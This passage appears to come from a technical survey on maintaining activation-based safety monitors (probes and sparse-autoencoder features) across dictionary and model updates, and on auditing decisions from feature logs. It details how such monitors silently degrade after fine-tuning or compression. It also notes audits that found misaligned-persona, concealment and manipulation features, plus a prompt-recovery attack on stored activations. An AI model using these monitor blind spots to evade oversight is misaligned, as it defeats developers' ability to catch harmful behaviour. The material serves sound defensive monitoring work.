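The old and new feature sets both cover the whole space, but the highest cosine between an old feature and a new one is 0.67, so no pair matches at a threshold of 0.7. The new features still carry the old information. If the encoder rows are the same vectors as the features and negative values become zero, then for the input (1, 0, 0), new features a and b are each 2/3 and c is 0, so the score a + b − c is 4/3. For (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the score is 0. This weighted sum of three new features replaces one old feature, which no single new feature could do.

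Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 properties had independent directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the 80 almost every time, while features for the other 20 reappeared about a quarter of the time. The mechanism can therefore produce unstable features, but it may not account for all of them in real models.

More training reduced the share of unstable features in GPT-2 at first, but the share levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of dictionary made a bigger difference. ReLU dictionaries had almost no unstable features but reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK dictionaries with similar sparsity. JumpReLU was a good compromise, with about 3% unstable features and nearly the same accuracy as TopK. The researchers also pooled features from many dictionaries, built a new dictionary from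 those that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal dictionary, but producing it requires several training runs.

### Predicting stability from a single dictionary

Most operators have one dictionary and can't practically train 95 more to find out which features are stable. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of stability within a single training run. They trained TopK dictionaries of 8,192 features on Pythia-70m with three seeds, and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other dictionaries.

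| Active features per token (k) | Stable features |
|---|---|
| 64 | 64% |
| 128 | 56% |
| 256 | 3% |

At k = 256, 69% of the features never fired, but that doesn't explain the collapse in stability, because only about 16% of the features that did fire were stable. In earlier tests, probes did better on dictionaries with more active features per token, so an operator may have to choose between better detection now and an easier move to the next dictionary.

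The percentages in the three studies aren't directly comparable. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder rows to match. Lim and colleagues required a feature to reappear in only two other dictionaries, which is much easier than reappearing in 95% of 95 dictionaries.

Lim and colleagues predicted which features were stable from six statistics: how often a feature fires, how strongly it fires on average, how much the reconstruction worsens without it, the length of its encoder vector, its encoder bias, and how crowded it is. Crowding is the average cosine between a feature's decoder column and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. A simple classifier using all six statistics reached an AUROC of 0.869 at k = 64. Crowding alone reached 0.816, and firing frequency alone reached 0.610.

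Crowded features were more stable than isolated ones. The researchers had expected the reverse, because it seems possible to divide a crowded region in many ways. Crowded features may be more stable because important concepts produce many related features in every run, while isolated features arise by chance from the starting weights.

The AUROC of 0.869 probably overstates how well the classifier would work on a complete dictionary. The researchers left out features that reappeared in only one of the other two dictionaries, which are presumably the hardest to classify. Someone has to train several dictionaries once to provide the classifier's training labels. The trained classifier transferred well to two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 small it reached 0.772 when the researchers rescaled the six statistics for that model, but only 0.414, worse than chance, when they didn't.

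### Carrying an old index over to a new dictionary

To move a monitor to a new dictionary, an engineer can first compare decoder columns and then check whether the matching features fire on the same tokens. Suppose the monitor uses old index 412, and two features in the new dictionary have a cosine above 0.7 with it. The engineer runs the same five tokens through both dictionaries:

| Feature | Decoder column | Cosine with old 412 | Values on five tokens | Correlation with old 412 |
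|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 412 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | – | 0, 3, 0, 0, 2 | – |
| New 88 | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 | 0, 6, 0, 1, 4 | 0.99 |
| New 5310 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.80 | 0, 0, 4, 0, 1 | −0.31 |

New feature 88 is the right replacement. Feature 5310 points in a similar direction but fires on different tokens. In practice, the engineer would use many thousands of tokens, including plenty on which the old feature fires.

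The values of feature 88 are about twice the old ones. If the monitor adds up weighted features, the engineer should halve this feature's weight. The engineer should also retest the threshold on labelled examples, since small differences in 32 features can add up.

Lim and colleagues' results suggest that matching features by cosine usually finds the right partner. Across their stable features at k = 64 and 128, the median correlation was 0.90 between partners and at most 0.03 for the second-best match. When they rotated one dictionary at random, no pair reached a cosine of 0.7. But all their dictionaries were trained on the same data in the same order, which probably makes features easier to match. An operator who retrains on newer data would probably find fewer matches.

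Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's researchers that every dictionary in the first Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Good matches between those dictionaries may therefore be little evidence that their features would match those of a dictionary trained from a new seed.

### When no match passes

The easiest solution is to keep the monitor on the old dictionary, which still works as long as the model is the same. A monitor that uses 32 ReLU or JumpReLU features needs only those 32 encoder rows and their constants, which take up very little memory. A TopK monitor needs the whole old encoder, because a feature fires only if its value is among the k largest.

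If the old dictionary can't be kept, the engineer can try to rebuild the missing feature from several new ones, as in the example with a, b and c. To do this, the engineer fits a weighted sum of the new features to the old feature's recorded values, which requires no labels. The weighted sum should then predict the old feature's values on held-out text. If it doesn't, the engineer can instead select features again from labelled examples or use a linear probe on the raw activations. Picking the nearest feature regardless of its cosine is the worst choice, because the monitor would keep running but its alarms would mean something else.

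### Updating the model under an unchanged monitor

Model updates are harder to notice because the monitor's files don't change. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Duan then updated the models and tested the unchanged probes on the same held-out prompts.

The two main types of update were quantization and LoRA. Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. LoRA takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it trains small extra matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Duan trained one LoRA adapter for following instructions, one for refusing unsafe requests and one for removing personal data. The benchmark covered each adapter both as a separate add-on and merged into the weights, as well as QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a quantized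 model.

Duan tested four monitors, for harmful requests, high-stakes conversations, personal data, and unsafe prompts among harmless ones that sound similar (which Duan calls refusal-compliance). Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, and Duan trained five versions of each on different subsets of the data. This gave 2,520 results. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop and an AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

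| Update | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization: INT8, NF4 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization: GPTQ, AWQ | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization: SmoothQuant type | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging an adapter made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the fine-tuning. QLoRA looks worst, but the benchmark had only one QLoRA adapter, trained for safety, while the LoRA results are averages over three adapters, so some of the gap may come from the training data.

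The results are also fewer than they seem, because they come from 84 combinations of model, monitor and update, each measured at six layers with five similar probes. The exact percentages could easily change with other models, but the contrast between quantization and fine-tuning appeared in both models and is too large to be an accident of the sample.

Some monitors suffered much more than others. These figures cover all the updates together:

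| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in detection at 1% false positives | Large drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% |

AUROC alone isn't enough to evaluate probes after an update. The high-stakes probes' median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share of targets they caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by 11.7 percentage points.

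The subject of a fine-tuning update doesn't reliably predict which monitors it will damage. Training the model to remove personal data harmed the personal-data probes most, but the refusal-compliance probes held up well even after safety training. An engineer therefore can't tell from an update's subject whether a monitor still works, and has to check it.

### Signals that vanish and signals that move

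A probe can fail after an update because the model no longer represents the target, or because it represents the target in a different direction. Suppose harmful requests have the activation (2, 0) before the update and harmless ones have (0, 2). A probe with weights (1, 0) and a threshold of 1 scores them 2 and 0, so it separates them.

If both types of request have the activation (1, 1) after the update, the signal has vanished from this layer, and no probe there can tell them apart. If harmful requests are now at (0, −2) and harmless ones at (2, 0), the signal has only moved. The old probe now scores harmful requests 0 and harmless ones 2, which is the wrong way round, but a new probe with weights (0, −1) would separate them correctly.

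Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cases. The median new probe recovered 98% of the lost AUROC, so in most cases the signal had moved. A monitor's failure is therefore no evidence that the model has stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Predicting which monitors will fail

Checking every monitor at every layer takes time, so Duan also trained models to predict the change in AUROC. The inputs were all available in advance and included the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the distance between the average activations of the two classes.

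The predictor should be compared with a lookup table of average drops for similar cases, which already does well. Duan scored both by rank correlation, where 1 means that the predicted order of the drops is exactly right. When Duan left a whole family of updates out of training, the best predictor reached 0.72 and the best table 0.58. For an unseen model, the scores were 0.67 and 0.64, so the predictor missed Duan's target of a 0.05 improvement. The benchmark includes only two models, so an operator of a third has little reason to trust the predictor over the table. Either can help the operator decide what to check first, but the operator still has to do the checks.

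### Realigning activations without labels

If the signal has moved, an engineer can run the same ordinary prompts through the old and new models and find a matrix A that maps each new activation as close as possible to the old one. The engineer then applies the unchanged probe to A times the new activation. In the example, A turns (x, y) into (−y, x), so (0, −2) becomes (2, 0) again and the old probe works. The prompts don't need labels, and the same matrix works for every probe at that layer.

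Duan tested realignment on 216 cases. The probe needed no repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired the other 111. The standard for a repair was low, since a probe only had to regain half of its lost AUROC or rise above 0.70, but typical results were much better. Probes for personal data returned to an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.86, compared with 0.855 before the update, and those for harmful requests to about 0.95 to 0.96, compared with 0.951. Random rotations and mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes much worse, so the improvement came from the real relation between the two models.

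Duan's paper doesn't specify how to fit the matrix, so a follow-up, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), tries two standard methods. Ridge regression allows any matrix but penalises large entries, while the orthogonal Procrustes method allows only rotations and reflections. Procrustes is less able to overfit a small set of prompts, but it can't undo stretching.

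Realignment needs activations from the old model, so the engineer should record them on a fixed set of prompts before retiring that model. Not needing labels saves less work than it might seem, because a label such as "harmful request" describes the prompt and remains valid after an update. If the original training prompts are available, the engineer can run them through the new model and train a new probe, which takes little time. Realignment is most useful when those prompts are gone or when dozens of probes share a layer.

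### Resetting the threshold

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* seems at first to contradict Duan's results. It tests probes on four base models and their fine-tuned versions, including reasoning models trained on about 800,000 examples. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the prompts used to develop them.

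These prompts came from XSTest, which Duan also used for the refusal-compliance monitor. That monitor was the most stable one, so the two studies agree where they overlap. The probes' performance also fell less than the angle suggested, probably because a probe measures activations along one direction, and movement at right angles to that direction doesn't change the reading. Testing a probe is therefore a better way to find out whether it still works than measuring the rotation.

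The thresholds transferred less well. At the same threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the reasoning models.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* describes several repairs that need no new labels. One rescores 1,000 stored harmless prompts and resets the threshold so that it again flags 1% of them. Another uses unlabelled traffic and sets the new threshold at the same rank among the scores as the old one. If the old threshold of 2.0 was the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, and the tenth-highest score after the update is 2.6, the new threshold is 2.6.

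Keeping the threshold at the same rank guarantees only that the monitor flags the same number of prompts. If the update has ruined the ranking, the monitor will flag the wrong prompts at the usual rate, and engineers can't detect this by counting alarms. They should therefore check the AUROC on labelled examples first.

### Using a base model's dictionary on a fine-tuned model

Duan's benchmark covers only linear probes. Operators who use sparse features often apply a dictionary trained on a base model to a fine-tuned version, because training a new dictionary takes a lot of compute. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) provided early support for this practice in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, where they found that dictionaries trained on the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B reconstructed the chat versions' activations nearly as well as dictionaries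 trained on the chat models.

The method usually worked, but it failed on the first Gemma 2B, whose chat version has weights unusually different from the base model's. It also failed on tokens with extremely large activations, such as the marker that begins a text, which make up under 1% of all tokens. Training the Mistral dictionary on another 5 million tokens fixed the failures on these tokens, compared with the 800 million needed to train a dictionary from scratch.

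A monitor needs the same features to fire for the same reasons after the model changes, and good reconstruction doesn't guarantee this. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) studied six pairs of base and chat models. When applied to chat models and chat data, the base models' dictionaries left a modest 7 to 8 percentage points more of the variance unexplained. Activations changed most on about 13% to 17% of tokens. Of the features that fired on such a token in either model, only 10% to 50% fired in both.

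The same paper also reports on features in Gemma 2 2B that fire more on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. Only 5 of the top 64 in the base model were also in the top 64 in the chat model, so an operator who selected features on the base model and deployed them on the chat model would have missed nearly all of the chat model's best ones. The two models received the instructions in different formats, which may explain part of the mismatch, but the operator would face the same change in format.

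A dictionary's cut-offs can turn a small change in a feature's input into a large change in its value. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1. If fine-tuning lowers its input from 1.05 to 0.95, its value falls from 1.05 to 0. The output of a linear probe on the same input would change by only 0.1 times the probe's weight. TopK dictionaries have a similar weakness, and even rounding differences between software builds can switch a borderline feature off.

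*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compared how much fine-tuning changed the raw activations and the sparse features of Gemma 3 1B. After fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of a reasoning task, the average cosine similarity with the originals at layer 22 was 0.960 for the raw activations but 0.557 for the sparse features. The features changed less in earlier layers, with a cosine of 0.874 at layer 7. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found a similar pattern in a diffusion language model, which writes text by filling in masked words. Dictionaries trained on the base model transferred well to the fine-tuned model except at the deepest layer.

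The damage may be concentrated in a few features. When *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on mathematics, most of the change occurred in a small subset of features. An average over the dictionary can therefore show little change even if a monitor's 32 features are among those affected. The engineer should check each of these features by running the same tokens through the old and new models and correlating its values, as when matching two dictionaries. If the correlation is low, the engineer should test the feature on labelled cases before concluding that it is damaged, because fine-tuning may have given it a new and useful role, as it did with some of the refusal features.

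### When compression changes sparse features

In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) tested whether sparse features survive quantization. Duan rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B to fewer and fewer bits and read the activations with an unchanged dictionary. A feature counted as surviving if its values before and after rounding had a correlation above 0.9.

| Bits per weight | Features that survived |
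|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% |
| 7 | 81.3% |
| 6 | 51.3% |
| 5 | 27.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% |

At 7 bits, the model predicted text slightly better than the original, even though nearly a fifth of its features had changed noticeably. An operator who checks only output quality would miss those changes. The model was quantized by simple rounding, which does more harm than the 4-bit methods in the linear-probe benchmark, so the two sets of results don't prove that features are more fragile than probes. At 6 bits, the features counted as not surviving were blurred rather than lost, and a monitor might still work with them.

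Features with high peak values were much more likely to survive. At 6 bits, 92% of the quarter with the highest peaks survived, compared with 5% of the quarter with the lowest. An engineer who expects to compress a model can therefore favor features with high peaks.

How much pruning (setting some weights to zero) worsens a dictionary's fit depends on the pruning method. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), the official dictionary for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1% of the variance unexplained on the original model. Removing half the weights with a method called Wanda raised this to 2.4%. Removing the smallest weights instead raised it to 7.7% and cut the average number of active features per token from 11.4 to 4.5.

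Engineers can also adapt the dictionary to the updated model. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) follows models through several generations of retraining. At the middle layer of a Gemma model, probes on the old dictionary's features got steadily worse, and training the dictionary further reversed much of the decline. Because further training changes the dictionary, the monitor needs new tests even if the indices stay in the same order.

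### Rechecking, realigning or retraining

The type of change determines where to start:

| Change | First step | If the monitor still falls short |
|---|---|---|
| New dictionary, same model | Keep the old dictionary for existing monitors | Match the features, then refit or reselect those without a match |
| Quantization to 8 bits | Recheck a sample of monitors | Reset the threshold |
| Stronger quantization or pruning | Recheck every monitor, and each sparse feature it uses | Realign, or reselect features |
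| Fine-tuning of any kind | Recheck every monitor and expect to realign | Retrain the probe or reselect features |
| Different base model | Retrain | Try another layer |

The last row is stricter because there is less reason to expect the old directions to carry over. In work on models that misbehave only when they encounter a trigger, directions that detected the misbehavior worked across models with the same base, but not across different bases. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, carried dictionaries between models of different sizes using a matrix and a constant vector. A transfer can therefore work, but an operator would have to test it as thoroughly as a new monitor.

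For a recheck, the engineer runs the unchanged monitor on stored labelled cases from before the update, at the old threshold, and acts on the result:

1. If the AUROC and both error rates are about the same, keep the monitor.
2. If the AUROC is the same but the error rates have changed, reset the threshold on harmless examples.
3. If the AUROC has fallen by 0.05 or more, or the monitor catches clearly fewer targets at the required false positive rate, realign the activations, reset the threshold and test again.
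4. If that doesn't restore it, train a new probe on the new activations, or select sparse features again, using the old labelled prompts.
5. If the new probe is also poor, try other layers. If none of them works, replace the monitor with one that reads the text.

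## Using feature records to audit decisions and failures

Stored records also let an operator investigate a single decision afterwards, for example when a user complains that a gate blocked a harmless request or a team wants to know why an AI agent failed at a task. An auditor may also want to check that a usually accurate monitor is right for a legitimate reason. These investigations require a log from which someone can recompute the decision.

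| What to log | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version, dictionary version and layer | An index has no meaning without them |
| Index, strength and token position of each feature that fired | They connect the score to places in the text |
| The text, or a way to retrieve it | A token position is useless without it |
| Weights, pooling rule and threshold | Engineers change these over time |
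| Score and action | The auditor can compare them with the recomputed result |
| Software build | Rounding can switch a borderline feature on or off |

### Tracing a blocked request

Suppose a mechanic asks a chatbot, "How do I test the detonator circuit in an airbag?", and the gate blocks the request. The monitor uses a weighted sum like NExT-Guard's, with a threshold of 2. The total first exceeded 2 at "detonator", where the log has these entries:

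| Index | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5120 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 880 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The total is 2.2. Index 5120 supplied most of it, but the gate would have allowed the request if either feature had been silent.

Neither feature has a label, so the auditor looks up the tokens on which each fired most strongly in other requests. Index 5120 fires on "detonator", "fuse" and "warhead", and index 880 on questions that begin "How do I". The auditor then replaces "detonator" with "igniter" and runs the request again. Index 5120 drops to 0.2, the total falls to 0.58, and the gate allows essentially the same question. To find out how often this happens, the auditor can search the log for other blocks in which index 5120 supplied most of the score and count how many of those requests were harmless.

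Attention carries information forward, so an earlier token can cause a feature to fire at a later one. Finding the cause therefore requires running the request again. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) describes a system that predicts whether clinical trials will finish. In one trial plan, a feature named "listing specific cancer subtypes or anatomical sites" fired most strongly on a line about patients' legal capacity. The trial was about rectal cancer, so the signal may have come from earlier text, but the feature's name may also be wrong, and the log doesn't show which explanation is correct.

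A token-by-token log also doesn't read like an account of the model's reasoning. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) clustered the sparse features of GPT-OSS-20B as it solved mathematics problems. The clusters switched at seemingly arbitrary tokens and mostly followed individual words, not stages of the solution.

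### How features get their labels

Reading examples by hand is practical for a few features but not for thousands, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes the standard method. Researchers collect the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and ask the model what they have in common. To test the resulting label, they give it to another model and check how well that model predicts where the feature will fire in new text. Alternatively, they have a model write new texts that fit the label and check whether the feature fires on them.

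The researchers can also label a feature by comparing its decoder direction with the vectors that the model uses to choose its next token, and listing the closest tokens.

These methods can give different labels for the same feature. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, examined one feature in an OpenAI model in three ways. Its closest tokens included "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". GPT-5 described the texts that activated it most as long political arguments. When the researchers turned the feature up, GPT-5 described the model's replies as provocative and incendiary. The researchers named it the "provocative" feature, but an auditor who had seen only the top texts might well have called it "politics".

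Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat a description as a hypothesis to be tested on new examples, including near misses. According to *DECODE* (2026), even these tests fail to detect absorption when features are tested one at a time, because the exceptions appear only under another feature's index.

Some useful labels describe how a feature behaves rather than a concept. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) sorted the features of seven robot control models into memorised, reactive and predictive ones. They classified a sample by hand, then trained a classifier on statistics such as how many episodes each feature fires in. An auditor could use the same approach to find unlabelled features that respond to only a few training episodes.

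### Recognising a feature from its name

Shen tested names on a much larger scale, using a dictionary of 65,536 features for Llama 3.1 8B. A language model received six passages from trial documents on which a feature was active and six on which it wasn't, and proposed two names for the feature. In a separate call, the model received only the names and twelve new passages, and had to pick out the six on which the feature was active.

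Shen scored the answers by Matthews correlation, which is 1 for a perfect result and about 0 for guessing, and kept the better name if its score was at least 0.7. A name could therefore pass with one error, or with two of the same kind, since missing two active passages gives 0.71. A name that missed one active passage and wrongly picked an inactive one fell short, at 0.67.

Only 1,772 of the 11,082 named features (16%) passed, and some of those may have passed by chance. Guessing by coin flip would pass about 1% of the time, and each feature had two names, so about 230 features could have passed by guessing alone.

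Shen then ran a stricter test on the 162 features that the system uses to predict whether a trial will finish. The model generated new names for them, using separate documents to propose names, choose between them and score the chosen name. The active passages were those on which the feature fired most strongly in the standard version of the test, and ranged evenly from weak to strong activation in the harder version. Shen also tested neurons and random directions that predicted the same outcome.

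| Units | Passed the standard test | Passed the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | 46% | 25% |
| Neurons | 25% | 7% |
| Random directions | 20% | 4% |

All 162 sparse features had passed the first test, but fewer than half passed the second. The neurons and random directions had not been preselected this way, so the comparison favored the sparse features. A fairer comparison used 167 attributes, such as pregnancy and allergy, that experts had marked in trial documents. Single sparse features detected 58 of these attributes with an F1 above 0.5, compared with 19 for random directions and 5 for neurons. Dictionaries seem to contain more units that people can name than the other two sets do.

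The harder test matters more for an audit because a moderate activation can push a score over a threshold, and a label based on a feature's strongest examples may not describe that activation.

A short list of features can mislead even when the features are named accurately. Shen's predictor multiplies one factor per feature to get the odds that a trial will stop early. For the rectal cancer trial, the explanation lists five features, with factors of 1.25, 1.25, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.78, and combines the other 30 into a factor of 1.92. Multiplying them all gives odds of 1.06, or a 52% chance of stopping early. With the five listed features alone, the odds would be 0.55, and the predictor would predict that the trial finishes. An auditor should therefore check whether the listed features are enough to produce the decision.

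### Why GPT-2 failed on sentences about keys

Auditing a model's failure is harder than auditing a gate, because nobody has a simple formula for how the model reached its answer. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tried to audit the failures of GPT-2 small. In their task, John and Mary go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model must supply the name "Mary". The model answered 239 of 300 such prompts correctly.

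For each of 24,576 features at layer 8, the researchers compared the average value on failed and successful prompts. Feature 17,491 differed most, averaging 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Its label on Neuronpedia is references to cryptographic keys, with an average score of 96 out of 100. GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which John hands over "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. An obvious explanation was that the model had confused door keys with encryption keys, and that this had disrupted its answer.

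The researchers then ran three checks:

- **Ablation.** Setting the feature to zero should have restored the right answers. Instead, the number of correct answers on the 45 prompts fell from three to two.
- **Raw activations.** A linear probe on the raw activations predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.929, against 0.927 for the 100 best features.
- **New prompts.** The researchers generated five sets of prompts from different random seeds. GPT-2 failed on 75% to 93% of the prompts about keys in every set, but index 17,491 ranked first in only one.

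These seeds changed the prompts but not the dictionary, so the last check doesn't measure seed stability. The change in the top feature is also smaller than it sounds, because the three features that replaced index 17,491 were all in the original top five with almost equal scores, and probably respond to the same word.

The failure on "keys" is real, but sorting the prompts by object would have revealed it without a dictionary. Features are more useful when nobody knows which property of the input to sort by. Here they explained little else, since removing the prompts about keys reduced the number of features that differed significantly from 146 to 5.

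### Tool calls that an agent never made

An ordinary log records an agent's actions, so it has no entry for a tool that the agent should have used but didn't. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) tried to detect these omissions from activations. Before each step, their program averages the activations of the last 32 tokens and converts them into sparse features at several layers. One probe then predicts whether the step needs a tool, and another predicts how risky the next tool call is.

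In a replay of recorded tasks, GPT-OSS 20B failed to call a tool on 34% of the steps that needed one. The probe flagged about three-quarters of these omissions. On the held-out test data, it wrongly flagged 225 (23%) of the 966 steps that needed no tool.

Probes on raw activations were more accurate than probes on features at detecting when a tool was needed, with 81.8% against 75.3% on GPT-OSS and 81.0% against 71.4% on Gemma 3 27B. On a second benchmark, the feature probes did better for GPT-OSS and worse for Gemma. Tatsat and Shater accept the lower accuracy because an auditor can inspect the features behind a warning.

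The labels are of little use to that auditor. The leading features for whether a tool is needed have labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language". Several of the risk features concern passwords and logging in, which looks more sensible, but the researchers had used keywords to sort the tools by risk and had put password and log-in tools in the high-risk group. In one trading example, the probe rated all five steps as high risk, including one that only looked up account information.

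When Tatsat and Shater set the ten strongest features to zero, the probe changed its verdict on 4 of 10 GPT-OSS steps. For Gemma, removing 200 features changed the verdict on only 1 of 10 steps. They altered only what the probe read, so the test shows what the probe relies on. They acknowledge that it can't explain why the agent skipped a tool.

### Warnings before a robot's failure becomes final

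*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) studied OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The researchers recorded 500 simulated attempts at ten household tasks, about half of them successful, and trained a dictionary of 2,048 features on the model's activations. A probe on these features predicted whether an attempt succeeded with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.80 for a probe on the raw activations.

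To test whether warnings came early enough to act on, the researchers restarted the simulator from saved moments in each failed attempt and let the robot try four times from each moment. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which at most 10% of these tries succeeded, which with four tries means none. Before that point, the AUROC was 0.71 for features and 0.65 for raw activations, with overlapping margins of error.

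| Alarm threshold | Successful attempts that raised an alarm | Failures caught before the point of no return | Median warning, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

Some individual features tracked the outcome closely. Of the 30 attempts that activated feature 480 most strongly, 29 failed. These attempts came from four tasks, and the robot was often almost motionless near the object it was supposed to move. Three other features had equally high failure rates, but all their top attempts came from a single task, putting two moka pots on a stove. The robot failed at that task 88% of the time, so these features may do little more than detect the task.

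A vision-language model wrote descriptions of what the robot was doing when selected features became active. Another model then tried to identify new clips on which a feature was active, given only its description. The average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when the researchers swapped descriptions between features. One description scored 0.42, worse than chance. The descriptions are useful as a group, but each one needs checking before an auditor relies on it. Rogers and colleagues call the features markers of success or failure, not causes.

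### What it takes to claim a cause

The record can fully explain the decision of a gate that adds up weighted features, because those features and the threshold determined it. For the model's own output, the record only lists which features were active. To claim that one of them caused the output, the auditor has to run the model again with that feature changed and check whether the behaviour changes. Unrelated behaviour should stay the same, and changes of the same size to random features should have much less effect.

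Suppressing the Qwen team's Chinese-language feature changed the output, but suppressing GPT-2's "keys" feature didn't help. The "keys" feature may still have played a part, since several features may act together or the damage may occur in an earlier layer.

Testing every feature this way takes too much compute for a dictionary of 2 million features. Dupre la Tour and Mossing first estimate each feature's effect with a method called attribution:

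δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation vector, ā is its average over many prompts, and d is the feature's decoder direction. The vector g measures how a small change in the activation would alter the loss, which is higher when the model assigns the reply a lower probability. Suppose the activation measures 3 along d, the average is 1, and the loss falls by 0.2 for each unit along d. Then δ is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so returning the feature to its average should raise the loss by about 0.4. The estimate assumes that the slope is constant, so it can be wrong for large changes.

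They applied this to a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health advice. They chose the 100 features whose attribution differed most between good and bad replies to the same prompts, using 35 pairs of replies. They also chose 100 features whose activations differed most between this model and a well-behaved one. When they turned features up or down, more of those on the attribution list changed the model's behaviour. An audit that ranks features only by how strongly they activated can therefore miss the most important ones.

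### Published audits by AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have both used internal features to investigate their own models. In 2025, OpenAI reported finding a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o while studying why training on bad advice in one subject can cause bad behaviour in others. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that the same kind of training weakened features related to helpful assistants, and that experiments linked those features causally to good behaviour.

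Anthropic used features in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the company found features related to concealment and strategic manipulation. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the assessment, Anthropic used attribution to find which features were causally important. A feature name such as "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" needs the same checks as any other label and is not evidence that the model feels guilt.

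Anthropic has also trained Claude to describe its own activations in words, using a method called natural language autoencoders. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and these descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible. This is useful in an audit because the developer can then correct the data.

### Storing the records

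The cost of a log depends on how much of each activation the operator keeps. Suppose a model has activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, like Llama 3.1 8B, and a dictionary of 65,536 features. An index then fits in 2 bytes, and a strength takes another 2 at ordinary precision. For one layer and a billion tokens a day, without compression, the totals are:

| What the operator stores | Bytes per token | Per day |
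|---|---|---|
| 32 indices with their strengths | 128 | 128 GB |
| Whole activation vector | 8,192 | 8.2 TB |
| Text only, at about 4 bytes per token | 4 | 4 GB |

The 32 indices take one sixty-fourth of the space only if the program doesn't store the zeros. Moghadasi and Ghaderi stored all 24,576 feature values for each prompt, which takes 32 times as much space as GPT-2's activation vector of 768 numbers. Text takes the least space, but it works as a record only if the operator also keeps the old model and dictionary.

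### Stored activations can reveal the text

Deleting users' messages and keeping only the activations doesn't protect users. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for standard transformers, two different prompts almost never produce the same activations. It also presents an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the exact prompt from those activations.

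SIPIT needs the model and the activation vector of every token at one layer. It tries possible first tokens until one produces the stored vector, keeps that token and moves on to the second. In principle the last vector alone identifies the whole prompt, but the researchers leave finding an efficient way to recover the prompt from it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies a similar attack on services that split a model between machines and send activations over a network.

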